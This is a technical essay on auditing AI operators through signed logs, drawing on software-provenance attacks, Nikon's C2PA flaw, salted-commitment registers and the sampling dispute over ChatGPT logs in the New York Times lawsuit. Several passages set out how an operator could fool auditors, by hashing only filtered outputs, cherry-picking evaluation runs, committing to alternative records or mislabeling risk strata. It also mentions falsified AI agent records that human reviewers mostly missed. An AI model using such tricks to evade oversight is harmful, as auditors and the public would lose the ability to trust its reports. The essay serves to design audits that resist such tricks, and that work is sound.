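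Rekor could have helped too. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a program that notifies developers whenever somebody signs with their identity. TanStack's maintainers would still have had to read the notification and realise that the release was not theirs. An unread log would have been of little use to them, just as one was of little use to Cloudflare.

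An independent party can test a package more directly by building it again from the same source. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields an identical file, a poisoned package will differ from the clean rebuild. The rebuild serves the same purpose as the independent ledger that Dai and colleagues kept for AI agents.

Even a clean rebuild does not prove that a program is harmless. In one of SLSA's examples, a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap added code to the official source that redirected funds to the contractor. Every honest rebuild would have included that code. A second person reviewing the change could have caught it, and the newest version of SLSA adds records of whether such reviews took place. An auditor can learn from those records that somebody approved the code, but not how carefully they read it.

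### Nx and axios: malware without provenance

Provenance was more useful when attackers stole a project's publishing rights but did not use its release process. This happened on 26 August 2025 to Nx, a set of programming tools with about 6 million installations a week. Strumpflohner describes in *S1ngularity* how the attackers stole a token that let them upload packages directly to npm. Those packages had no provenance, which is how the Nx team detected the attack and knew that its own build system had not produced them.

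The missing records did not stop anyone from installing the packages, which stayed available for four hours. npm accepted the packages without the records, whereas Chrome rejects unlogged certificates.

The same gap remained seven months later. On 31 March 2026, attackers used the account of the lead maintainer of axios, another JavaScript package, to publish two malicious versions. These also lacked provenance, and VentureBeat notes that nothing rejected them even though earlier versions had it. One security scanner flagged the malware after six minutes, but the first infections came within 89 seconds. The maintainers' timeline, reproduced on the security mailing list oss-security (Solar Designer, 2026), shows that npm removed the malicious versions almost three hours after the first one appeared.

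So a missing record can expose a substitution only if the project normally signs everything and somebody acts when a record is missing. The same would apply to an AI operator's log. If only 60 percent of a chat service's outputs carry signatures, an auditor can infer very little from an unsigned one.

After the attack, Nx switched to publishing with temporary tokens, the arrangement that TanStack's attackers later abused. It also began requiring a person to approve every release with a second authentication step. That approval seems more likely than the tokens to stop an attack like the one on TanStack, because code running inside the build could not complete it alone. GitHub, which owns npm, introduced a similar but optional approval step for all projects in May 2026. In June it restricted the sharing of stored files between trusted and less trusted builds, and in July its update tool began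 waiting at least three days before proposing a new version of a package. Outsiders spotted the TanStack malware in 20 minutes, so that delay would have protected anyone who relied on the tool, whatever the provenance showed.

### Nikon: a camera that signed an AI-generated picture

A camera can sign a photograph at the moment of capture, before anyone can edit it. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The camera signs a hash of the image together with details of its origin, so a newspaper can check that the picture hasn't changed since the camera signed it. Canon (2026) began offering such a system to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026.

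Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on 4 September, the day Nikon confirmed it, and noted that the feature was officially still in beta. The fault was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one. The camera accepted a frame from a camera model without C2PA signing and signed the combined picture as its own.

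Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. This did not require breaking the camera's cryptography, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains. The signature was genuine and the file was unchanged, but the claim that the picture had come through the camera's lens was false. The camera signed whatever was in its memory without checking how it had got there.

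Nikon suspended the service and then told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, which also removed the proof of origin from genuine photographs. Revocation did not fully solve the problem, though Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera could continue signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. Tools for checking C2PA images also did not check for revocation by default, so they still validated the pug image. When Horshack forced a tool to check for revocation, the image failed validation.

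A trusted timestamp, which Canon's system includes, can limit this kind of damage if a signing device becomes unreliable on a known date, because signatures made before that date can still be trusted. It would have made little difference to Nikon's users because the flaw had existed since the feature launched.

Even a camera with no such flaw can produce a misleading signed image. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the camera correctly signs a real photograph of a screen. A newspaper that used the photograph as evidence of an event would be assuming that the event took place in front of the camera, which the signature does not certify.

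### The point at which an AI operator takes the hash

A valid signature on the hash of a prompt or an output shows who vouched for it, but its value to an auditor is limited by where the operator took the hash. In a chat service, text passes through several programs between the user and the model, and any of them may change it.

| Point of hashing | What the record describes | What may differ elsewhere |
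|---|---|---|
| The user's app sends the prompt | The words the user typed | The operator may add instructions or cut the text |
| The model receives its input | The full text given to the model | The user may have typed something else |
| The model produces an answer | The raw answer | A filter may block or rewrite it |
| The answer leaves the operator's servers | The text sent to the user | The app may display it differently |

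Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 1,000 requests in a month, and a filter replaces 950 of those answers with refusals before they leave the servers. If the operator hashes the raw answers, the log commits it to 1,000 harmful texts, most of which no user received. If the operator hashes the text it sends, the log commits it to 950 refusals and 50 harmful answers. Both logs are accurate, but an auditor needs the first to learn how the model behaves and the second to learn what reached the public. Hashing at both points would also show how often the filter replaced an answer.

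The table assumes that each program passes on what it received. A faulty or malicious program that runs just before hashing can swap the text, and the signer will then sign the substitute, as Nikon's camera did. The false test results in Dai and colleagues' experiment got into both logs the same way.

An operator could borrow the Level 3 rules and run its signing software on a separate machine that the chat servers can't tamper with. That would help against a hacker or a single dishonest engineer, but not against the company itself, which controls both machines. The SLSA guidance likewise says Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build service. Software projects usually rent their build service from another company, which has little reason to lie for them, whereas an AI operator that signs its own logs is both the software producer and the signing service. SLSA states that it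 offers no solution for malicious producers of closed-source software, the category that most resembles a chat service with a hidden model.

Build records could still help an auditor answer a narrower question about refusals. If the auditor has read the source code of the operator's safety filter and found it sound, provenance from an outside build service can show that a particular program file was built from that code, so the auditor doesn't have to inspect the finished program. It doesn't prove that the chat servers were running that file when a given request arrived, and Beshane's decision receipts don't prove this either.

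### Earning the check mark

npm shows a green check mark beside any version with provenance. npm's *Viewing package provenance* says only that the mark means the package was published with provenance, but a hurried user could easily read it as a sign of safety. If users choose packages by the mark, developers have a reason to earn it as cheaply as possible. Level 3 usually requires major changes to the build service, and a project can get the mark without them. Attackers have a reason to earn it too, and TanStack's attackers met the requirement for it in full.

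A rule that required AI operators to "sign a hash of every output" would create a similar incentive. In the example above, an operator could comply by hashing only what leaves its servers, and then report 50 harmful answers when the model had produced 1,000. It could also comply by signing records that nobody compares with what users received. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify at what stage outputs must be hashed and require checks with test prompts.

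Provenance can help investigators even when it fails to stop an attack, because it shows them where to look. Both software cases support this. The Nx team knew from the missing records that its release process had not produced the malware, so it could concentrate on how the attackers had obtained the publishing token. TanStack's records pointed to one repository and one set of release instructions. SLSA Level 2 is also meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. That risk should deter a large AI company more than an anonymous thief.

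Provenance also assigns responsibility, but to a system rather than a person. The signatures on the malicious packages named TanStack, although its developers had not written the malware. Identifying the system may be enough for an auditor of an AI company, because the company is answerable for what its own systems sign. If a user shows that a signed refusal is false, the company can blame a bug or an intruder, but it can deny that the record came from its systems only by claiming that someone stole or forged its key. The auditor can check each of these explanations against access records, software versions and other users' receipts from the same hour.

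## Opening one field of a record and hiding the rest

An auditor who wants to know which software version signed a false refusal needs one field of the record, not the user's conversation. If the operator hashed the whole record at once, it has to open the whole record or none of it. Under selective disclosure, the operator hashes each field separately, so it can later open the fields an auditor needs and keep the rest hidden.

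*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) applies this to a public register of the AI systems a company runs. The register also lists events such as evaluations, incidents and suspensions, but not requests. The document is an Internet-Draft, first posted in August 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

### One hash for each field

The operator computes a commitment for every field:

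c = H(name, 0, salt, 0, value)

The zeros are single bytes that separate the parts. The salt has at least 128 bits, and the operator may never reuse it for another field or record. Including the field's name stops the operator from passing off one field as another. Without it, the operator could commit to "none" for special categories of data and later open that commitment as the list of outside companies that receive the data.

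The operator sorts the commitments by field name and makes them the leaves of a small Merkle tree. The record in the register contains the tree's root, the field names and the commitments. The operator keeps the salts and the hidden values.

IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a published standard for signed digital credentials such as identity cards, uses the same method. It hides the names of undisclosed fields as well as their values. It also writes the salt, name and value as a list with each item in quotation marks, which avoids a weakness in Reilly's formula.

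Reilly sets a minimum salt length but no fixed length, and a salt can contain a zero byte, so the operator can open one hash to two different values. Suppose it hashes the name "regions", a zero byte, sixteen random bytes, a zero byte, "EU", a zero byte and "US". It can open this as a sixteen-byte salt followed by "EU", a zero byte and "US", which some programs would display as "EU" because they stop reading at a zero byte. It can also open it as a nineteen-byte salt followed by "US". Requiring salts of exactly sixteen bytes would rule out the second opening.

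Collision resistance also matters more in an audit than in an identity check. IETF recommends a collision-resistant hash function but does not consider this essential for credentials, presumably because the issuer of an identity card has little reason to prepare two versions of it. An AI operator under audit may have a good reason to prepare two versions of a record. If it were allowed to shorten its hashes to 64 bits, it could find two values with the same hash in about 2^32 attempts, or roughly four seconds at a billion attempts a second.

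### Opening the region field

Reilly's sample record, number 4127, describes a customer support assistant at Acme, an invented company. Anyone can read that the assistant is in production, processes personal data, does not supply training data and works with a human in the loop. Ten fields are hidden, including the regions where Acme processes the data, how long it keeps the data and which outside companies (subprocessors) receive it.

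A customer asks where its data goes. Acme sends the name of the region field, its value, its salt and four hashes from the tree. The customer then makes four checks:

1. Hash the name, salt and value. The result must equal the seventh commitment in the record, which begins aa41.
2. Combine that commitment with the four hashes. The result must equal the root of the record's fields, which begins 6e2b.
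3. Confirm that this root is the one in record 4127 of the register.
4. Confirm that record 4127 lies under a register root that the customer already holds.

The last check is the easiest to forget. Without it, Acme could write a new record for each customer, listing whatever region that customer preferred, and the first two checks would still pass. Reilly says that an opening checked without the register proves "only that someone signed a value". The customer must also confirm that an independent party holds the register root. If any step fails, the software must report failure and not give a partial result.

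The customer also has to look for later revisions. In Reilly's example, Acme adds a subprocessor in record 4390, so the list in record 4127 is out of date. An operator could still open the old list, and all four checks would pass. The customer can catch this by searching the register, because record 4390 names the changed field and refers back to record 4127.

Acme signs the whole response, including the customer's name and an expiry date 90 days away. This makes a leak traceable, as Reilly says, but only if the leaker forwards the signed response. A customer could instead pass on just the value and salt, which are enough to convince anyone who can read the register. Every recipient of that field gets the same salt, so Acme would not know which of them had leaked it. The customer also still has the value and salt after the expiry date.

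Signing the response protects the set of opened fields. Under the IETF standard, a credential without an additional signature from its holder stays valid even if someone removes some of the opened fields in transit. A regulator who received such a file through a third party could then blame the operator for a gap the third party created.

If Acme sends customer data to Singapore and records "EU", the customer's checks all pass, but the false entry is now dated and signed.

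### Erasing a field

To reconcile a register that only grows with a person's right to have data erased, Reilly proposes that the operator destroy the value and its salt in every copy it controls, including backups, and then add an erasure record. That record lists the affected entry and fields, the time and the legal basis, but does not identify the person who asked. The commitment stays in place, so an auditor can still verify the rest of the register.

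Reilly states three limits. The first is that erasing a field does not delete copies the operator has already disclosed. Only a contract can require a customer who received the field to delete it.

The draft also warns that a value with few possibilities can still be guessed from its commitment after erasure, but this requires a surviving copy of the salt, for example in a forgotten backup. Reilly writes in the security section that someone without the salt cannot test guesses at all. Even for a yes-or-no field, an attacker would have to try up to 2^128 salts. The practical danger is therefore incomplete deletion, which an auditor cannot detect from the register.

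Such an erasure may still not satisfy the law. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction where the question is settled, and advises operators to keep fields that may contain personal data out of the register altogether.

In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, finalised guidelines on a closely related question, the storage of personal data on blockchains. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) summarises them. The EDPB treats even a salted hash of personal data as personal data. But it considers that a commitment that hides its contents perfectly no longer relates to anyone once the operator has deleted the data and the value needed to open the commitment. Erasure must also be effective, which can mean deleting copies held by other parties, so a contract requiring deletion might not be enough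 if customers ignore it.

Reilly's commitments are salted hashes and do not hide perfectly. Perfect hiding means every possible value fits the commitment equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the right one. Someone who could try every 128-bit salt with every plausible value would almost certainly find that only the true value fits Reilly's hash. No one can do this in practice, but the theoretical possibility leaves the legal category uncertain. A perfectly hiding commitment would be worse for an auditor in one respect, because an operator with enough computing power could open it to any value.

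The board has declined to resolve this uncertainty. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, asked it to confirm that destroying keys or deleting the data kept off the chain fulfils the right to erasure. EDPB (2025) had seemed to agree in a plain-language summary, which said that after such a deletion "the proof alone can't be used to identify anyone". But EDPB (2026), in a report on its consultation, said that requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant misread the guidelines. Part of the guidelines may also not apply to a register run by and for one company, because EDPB excludes chains controlled by a single entity from that part, though it suggests that the same safeguards could be useful there.

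### A signed statement of what the register covers

Selective disclosure works only for systems that the operator has registered. Reilly's answer to omissions is a completeness attestation, a signed statement that the operator should publish at least every quarter. It has to specify:

- **the boundary**, meaning the companies, business units and purchasing channels that the register is supposed to cover;
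- **the discovery method**, such as reviewing expenses, inspecting network traffic or relying on staff to declare what they use;
- **the known gaps**, meaning areas inside the boundary that the method does not reach.

The operator also gives the period covered, the role responsible for the statement, and the number of active systems under a particular register root.

Suppose Acme attests in June that its register covers all its European offices, with no known gaps. In September, a journalist finds that the Paris office has been using an AI system to screen job applicants since March, and the register has no entry for it. The omission contradicts a statement that Acme signed before the story came out. Without that attestation, Acme could say that the register was never meant to include recruitment.

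However, the system came to light through the journalist, not the attestation. Reilly acknowledges this and tells auditors to compare the register with independent signals, such as payments to AI suppliers, the destinations of network traffic and the list of applications staff can log in to. *AI Governance Verified* (2026), another Internet-Draft, bases its attestations on reconciliation across eight areas of control.

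An operator can also protect itself by promising little. It could draw a narrow boundary, list "recruitment" as a known gap or rely entirely on staff declarations, and its attestation would still be valid. An auditor should therefore read the boundary and the gaps before relying on the count, and Reilly says to treat a register based only on self-declaration as weak evidence of completeness. The auditor should also ask why a boundary has shrunk from one quarter to the next.

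### Whether to commit to prompts at all

Reilly forbids operators to put prompts, outputs, names or other direct identifiers of people in the register, even as commitments. A commitment hides a value from people who don't know it, but anyone who has the salt can confirm a correct guess. In an incident record, confirming that a particular person was affected could itself do harm.

The concern applies even if the operator has deleted the text of the prompts but kept the salts. At 16 bytes each, the salts for a billion prompts take up only 16 gigabytes. A thief who copied them could test guesses against every commitment in a public register. An employer with the salts might try sentences that a particular employee was likely to have typed. Deleting the salts along with the prompts prevents this attack, but it also makes it impossible to open the prompts for an auditor later.

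Reilly wants a register that companies can publish, copy widely and archive for decades without exposing anyone. Leaving out prompts makes this much easier. It also reduces the risk that an inventory of systems gradually becomes a record of which employees used them. The draft separately prohibits such a record.

Kamimura hashes every prompt because the refusal draft is meant to let outsiders check individual refusals, which a register of systems would not help them do. Even if X had published a flawless register entry for Grok in January 2026, listing its purpose, model and oversight arrangements, nobody could have used it to check whether Grok had refused a given request.

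Kamimura's choice to commit to individual requests seems right for an audit of refusals, but the operator doesn't need to publish the commitments. It could keep salted commitments in a private log and anchor only the root and the number of entries. The auditor would receive individual commitments with their inclusion proofs, while the public would have no separate hashes to test. The operator would still have to protect the stored salts, and people outside the audit could no longer look up their own prompts without help. Receipts like those in the schemes for chat users could restore that ability for users who keep them.

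### Choosing which records to open

Selective disclosure lets an operator open only the records that make it look good. Suppose a company tests its model for dangerous answers, and the model passes one time in ten. The company runs the test 20 times in March and commits to each result. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If an auditor asks for "a safety evaluation from March", the company can probably open one that the model passed, and every cryptographic check will succeed.

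A dishonest operator can also commit to several versions of the same record. For example, a forecaster who wants to appear able to predict three yes-or-no events can publish eight salted hashes, one for each possible combination of answers, and later open only the correct one. Because of the salts, the other seven look like unrelated data. An AI operator could likewise log one entry in which it allowed a request and another in which it refused, then open whichever one it later needs.

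Binding ensures only that each commitment opens to one value, so it does not prevent either trick. The auditor also needs rules about how many commitments there are and who chooses among them.

**Each event should have one numbered slot.** If the operator assigns number 600 to a request, the log may hold only one decision for that number. Kamimura has an equivalent rule that every attempt must have exactly one outcome. The number must belong to the event, not just to a position in the log. Reilly's register numbers its entries without gaps, but Acme could still register the same assistant twice under different system identifiers, with different hidden regions, and show each customer the more convenient record. An auditor might notice the two similar public descriptions, but the numbering alone would not reveal the duplication.

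For evaluations, the operator should reserve a numbered log entry before each run. If it then ran a test 20 times and reported only one result, the log would still contain 20 entries, and the auditor could ask about the other 19. If the operator commits only after seeing a result, it can leave failed runs out of the log.

Corrections also need their own slot. In Reilly's design, operators may not edit an entry and must record any change in the permitted uses of data before it takes effect. Suppose Acme commits to using customer messages only to answer support requests, starts using them for marketing in March and revises the entry in May. A customer with a marketing email from March could show that Acme had broken its recorded commitment, because the March roots do not contain the revision.

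**The anchored root should come with a fixed count.** Otherwise, the operator could claim that inconvenient entries never existed. *CPP Core*, a related draft (Kamimura, 2026), requires verifiers to compare the size of the tree with a sealed count of events. The root alone does not always establish the number of entries, because some Merkle trees fill an uneven row by repeating the last entry. In such a tree, the entries A, B and C produce the same root as A, B, C and C. The construction by Laurie and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by not repeating entries.

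**The auditor should choose the entries after the operator has anchored the root.** The operator then can't prepare favourable versions of the chosen records. Choosing at random also lets the auditor estimate how common a problem is, as the next section explains. Reilly allows operators to log the disclosure requests they receive, so others could later check whether an auditor had asked probing questions or accepted whatever was offered.

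**A refusal to open should count as a failure.** Suppose an auditor asks for 100 records. The operator opens 93, two of which show violations, and says it cannot open the other seven. Ignoring those seven would give a violation rate of about 2 percent. The auditor should report that between two and nine of the 100 records show violations, and that the operator failed to produce seven. The operator would then gain nothing by withholding its worst records.

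Erasure complicates this rule, because the operator may have had a legal duty to destroy some of the salts. To check whether a field was erased in response to the request, the auditor can obtain the latest register root before naming the records it wants. If the erasure record is already under that root, the request did not prompt the erasure. If the record appears only later, the operator should explain the timing. Even an early erasure record proves only that the operator reported an erasure, so a large number of them in one troublesome week would still be suspicious.

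### What hidden records still reveal

Even when every field is perfectly hidden, a log still shows when the operator added entries and how many. If an image service writes two entries for every request, a competitor who sees the daily count can work out how many requests it handles. Reilly notes that a burst of suspensions can reveal an incident before the company reports one, and that the number of registered systems reveals the scale of a company's AI use.

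The risk is greater for individuals when the log covers requests. Kamimura acknowledges that timestamps reveal patterns of activity and that session identifiers link requests. The draft's records may also give the category of a refusal in plain text, and one of its suggested categories is the promotion of self-harm. Suppose a log shows a refusal in that category at 02:14, and an employer's network records show that only one member of staff was using the service at that time. The employer then knows that this person's request was refused as promoting self-harm, without reading any prompts and even if the log replaces the user's name with a pseudonym.

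Hiding the record's timestamp may not be enough either. Kamimura recommends event identifiers in a format called UUIDv7, which begins with the time in milliseconds, so an operator that published the identifier would still reveal the time.

Recipients who are shown different fields of the same record can also combine what they learn. One customer might learn which regions Acme uses and another which subprocessors, and they can use the record number to see that both facts concern the same system. The IETF warns of the same problem with credentials. Recipients who share what they received can recognise a credential even if its holder opened none of the hidden fields, because the hashes and signature are the same each time.

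Operators can reduce these leaks by adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule. Reilly recommends this where timing is sensitive, but also requires operators to publish a new root immediately after an incident or suspension. Observers can therefore infer from an off-schedule root that something has gone wrong. The public may have to learn of the incident this early because publishing the root promptly helps auditors by giving the operator less time to rewrite its account.

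Batching a day's request log entries and releasing them together at midnight hides when each user was active, but the auditor then cannot check the order of attempts and outcomes. Registering refusals daily has the same drawback. One compromise is to send roots to the independent anchor holder every few minutes and publish only the daily root.

The IETF recommends adding decoy hashes that correspond to no field, to hide how many fields a record has. An operator could also add decoy entries to hide its traffic volume. But in an audit, an operator that does not want to open entry 600 can then claim that it is a decoy. The operator should therefore make each decoy an ordinary salted commitment to the word "decoy", which it can open on request like any other entry.

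## Opening a random sample of a log

An auditor who cannot read a whole log can open entries at random and estimate how common a fault is. By opening about 3,000 conversations, the auditor can test whether a chat service goes wrong as often as once in a thousand conversations, even if the log holds billions. Testing for rarer faults requires opening far more. In the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, publishers looking for a rare event obtained 20 million conversations, and the two sides then disputed whether that sample still represented the log.

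### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and in May 2024 they asked for the logs of conversations related to their work. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it could not simply search for these conversations because it compresses old ones before moving them to offline storage. Only a little metadata, such as the date, stays searchable. The two sides therefore agreed to decompress a sample.

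The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they picked nearly 20 million from a metadata list that OpenAI had given them months earlier. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' chats.

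OpenAI began removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said this was not anonymisation, because medical details, finances and confidential source code would remain. Its concern had good precedent. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

OpenAI wanted to hand over much less. In an updated filing in December, OpenAI (2025) set out a proposal to find the relevant conversations using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words shared with an article. The publishers would receive only those conversations, plus labels from automatic classifiers describing the rest. The publishers' own expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200.

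On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). In her view, OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the court's confidentiality order were inadequate. When she refused to reconsider in December, she added that the conversations without news content were also relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's defences. Those conversations are also needed to calculate how often news content appears.

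District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had already delivered the sample, with over 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", according to a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off a decision on sanctions, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In July, the Times and 16 other news organisations filed a new motion for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

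### How many entries to open

Suppose a share p of the entries in a log is bad. One random opening misses them with probability 1 − p, and k openings all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one bad entry is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − p)^k has to equal 0.05. When p is small, this works out at roughly k = 3/p.

| Share of bad entries | Openings for a 95% chance of finding one | If the reviewer recognises half of them |
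|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 6 million |

As long as the sample is a small part of the log, the number of conversations to open depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the log. An operator with 100 billion conversations needs to open about as many as one with 10 million. At a minute per conversation, one person could read 3,000 in 50 hours, but reading 20 million would take 167 people a full year.

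The last column assumes a reviewer who misses half of the bad entries, which has the same effect as halving p. This assumption may be generous. The human panel in Dai and colleagues' study recognised only 37 percent of falsified agent records, and at that rate an auditor would need 2.7 times as many openings as one who missed none. Software can read faster, but it also raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one clean conversation in a thousand would produce about 20,000 false flags in the ChatGPT sample, where the publishers expected 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations.

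A clean sample limits how many bad entries the log is likely to contain, but that number may still be large. If an auditor opened 20 million entries and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad entries could still be as high as about 3 in 20 million. In a hypothetical log of 100 billion entries, that would be 15,000 bad entries, or 30,000 if the reviewer recognised only half of the bad entries in the sample.

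Measuring a rate takes more openings than finding one example. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduces an article, a sample of 3,000 has a 3 percent chance of containing any such conversation. A sample of 300,000 would contain about three, too few to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. In a sample of 20 million, the publishers could expect about 200, give or take 28 by chance, which is precise enough to use in an argument about damages.

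OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, a standard rule for choosing a sample size, in support of its proposed sampling method. For a large population, the formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. If about half of all conversations have some feature, 9,604 of them are enough to measure its share to within one percentage point. For a feature found in one conversation in 100,000, a margin of one percentage point would be useless, because it is a thousand times the rate itself. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value takes 38 million conversations. So the formula can justify a tiny sample or an enormous one, and the parties have to agree on the margin before it settles anything.

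### Committing before the draw

The formula assumes that every entry has the same chance of selection and that nobody has removed the bad ones first. An auditor can secure both conditions by following these steps:

1. The operator anchors the root of the whole log for a stated period, together with the number of entries, N.
2. Both sides write down how many entries they will open, what counts as bad and when the openings are due. They also name a future random value, such as the number that a public randomness service will publish at noon on 1 June.
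3. When that value (the seed) appears, anyone can calculate the positions to open. The first is H(seed, 1) modulo N, the second is H(seed, 2) modulo N, and so on, skipping repeats.
4. The operator immediately protects those entries from deletion, then opens each one with its inclusion proof. The left and right turns in the proof must lead to the position drawn, so the operator cannot substitute a neighbouring entry.
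5. The auditor counts every entry that the operator fails to open as a failure.

The proofs add very little data. In a log of 100 billion entries, each proof has up to 37 hashes, so the proofs for 3,000 openings total about 3.6 megabytes.

The order of the first three steps matters because an operator that knows the positions before it commits can replace the bad entries at those positions and leave the rest. An operator that can calculate the positions from a root before committing to it can also cheat. If the root itself is the seed, the operator can change the salt of one entry, which gives a new root and therefore a new sample, and repeat until the sample contains no bad entries. When a sample has a 95 percent chance of catching a bad entry, one sample in twenty will miss them all, so the operator needs about twenty attempts. Each attempt takes a few dozen hashes.

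If the parties do not trust any public source, they can generate the seed together. The operator publishes a commitment to a random number, the auditor announces another number, the operator reveals its own, and both parties hash the two numbers together to get the seed. Neither party can control the seed, because each picks its number without knowing the other's. But the operator learns the seed first and might refuse to reveal its number if the sample looks unfavorable, so a refusal has to count as failing the audit.

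They also have to decide whether one entry is a single prompt with its answer or a whole conversation. In the ChatGPT case, each of the 20 million conversations contains several prompts and answers, whereas a similar lawsuit against Anthropic used a sample of 5 million single prompts with their answers. A user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking messages, and an auditor who opens one of them at random would see nothing wrong. Drawing whole conversations and opening every message in them therefore seems better for a safety audit.

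### What a commitment would have added to the ChatGPT sample

If OpenAI had anchored a daily root and count from December 2022, the publishers could have compared those counts with the metadata list it supplied in 2025 and seen how many conversations had disappeared before they made their selection. Without the counts, they depended on OpenAI's account of its own storage. A commitment made in 2025 would have covered only the conversations that were left by then.

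Whether the missing conversations matter depends on how they differ from the rest. OpenAI argued against having to preserve logs it would normally delete. In an order issued on 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York pointed out that OpenAI was assuming the deleted and retained conversations were essentially alike, so that deletion would not affect a sample.

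If a million of the 100 billion conversations in the illustrative log reproduce news articles, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 of them. If a random tenth of the log is deleted, the expected number is still 200. But if that tenth includes half of the relevant conversations, only 500,000 remain among 90 billion, and the sample will contain about 111. This could happen without bad faith by the operator, because someone who has used ChatGPT to get past a paywall may be more inclined to delete the conversation than someone who has asked for a recipe.

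The anchored counts would prove that a tenth of the log was missing, but they could not show which of these two cases applied or restore the missing text.

The commitment would also have exposed substitutions. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the court told it to stop, lost over a million of the conversations they had selected, and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error", a number they took from an email by OpenAI's lawyers. Their motion puts the total at 10 percent of the sample, although these two figures come to about 9 percent. The plaintiffs also allege that the changes left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied with the order to produce the sample.

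With a prior commitment, every substitute would have failed the check in step 4, and the publishers could have counted the gaps themselves. If an audit needs replacements, the parties can take the next positions from the same seed so that the operator can't choose them, but the result should still include the original gaps.

Counting each gap as a failure works well for common faults. If an auditor opens 3,000 entries and the operator cannot produce three, the gaps add at most one in a thousand to the fault rate. For rare faults, the gaps can far outnumber the faults. The publishers expected at most 1,200 relevant conversations, so counting 1.7 million unknown ones as relevant would raise the maximum share from 0.006 percent to almost 9 percent. The auditor can report both figures, but neither is much use for calculating damages. Unless a court or contract penalises gaps separately, the operator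 could spoil any search for a rare fault by losing a small part of the sample.

A commitment would not have settled the privacy dispute, and redacted text is hard to check against one. Once OpenAI removes a name from a conversation, the text no longer matches the hash of the original. Giving the publishers the original salt would not help them check the redacted version, and it would let them test guesses at the missing names. If each sentence were hashed separately, the operator could withhold whole sentences and the rest could still be checked, but a thousand redactions per conversation would require something closer to a hash for each word. It would be simpler for a neutral reviewer to compare a few hundred redacted conversations with the committed originals. If the redaction software had damaged one conversation in a hundred, 299 comparisons would probably reveal it.

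A hash commitment also could not have helped anyone decide which definition of relevance to use. According to OpenAI's letter, the publishers later argued that 14 to 24 percent of ChatGPT logs were relevant, citing research that classified that share as "seeking information". OpenAI replied that a question about the number of stars in the Milky Way has nothing to do with the lawsuit. Under the two definitions, the number of relevant conversations in the same sample could be anywhere from 200 to 4.8 million. This is why the second step of the protocol requires a definition of "bad" before the draw.

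### Sampling by outcome or risk label

An auditor can find rare faults with fewer openings by dividing the log into groups, called strata, and sampling more heavily where faults are likely. Suppose an operator's log has 100 million entries, of which 1,000 are bad. The operator's filter has labelled one million entries as high-risk, including 900 of the bad ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry, the auditor would need to open about 300,000 entries sampled from the whole log, but only about 3,300 sampled from the high-risk group.

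This saving depends on labels that the operator assigns. If it labels all thousand bad entries as ordinary, the high-risk group will contain none. The auditor can also open 3,000 entries from the ordinary group, but a clean result rules out only rates above one in a thousand, which still allows 99,000 bad entries among 99 million. A check this small can therefore expose a filter that routinely mislabels entries, but not an operator that has deliberately hidden a thousand of them.

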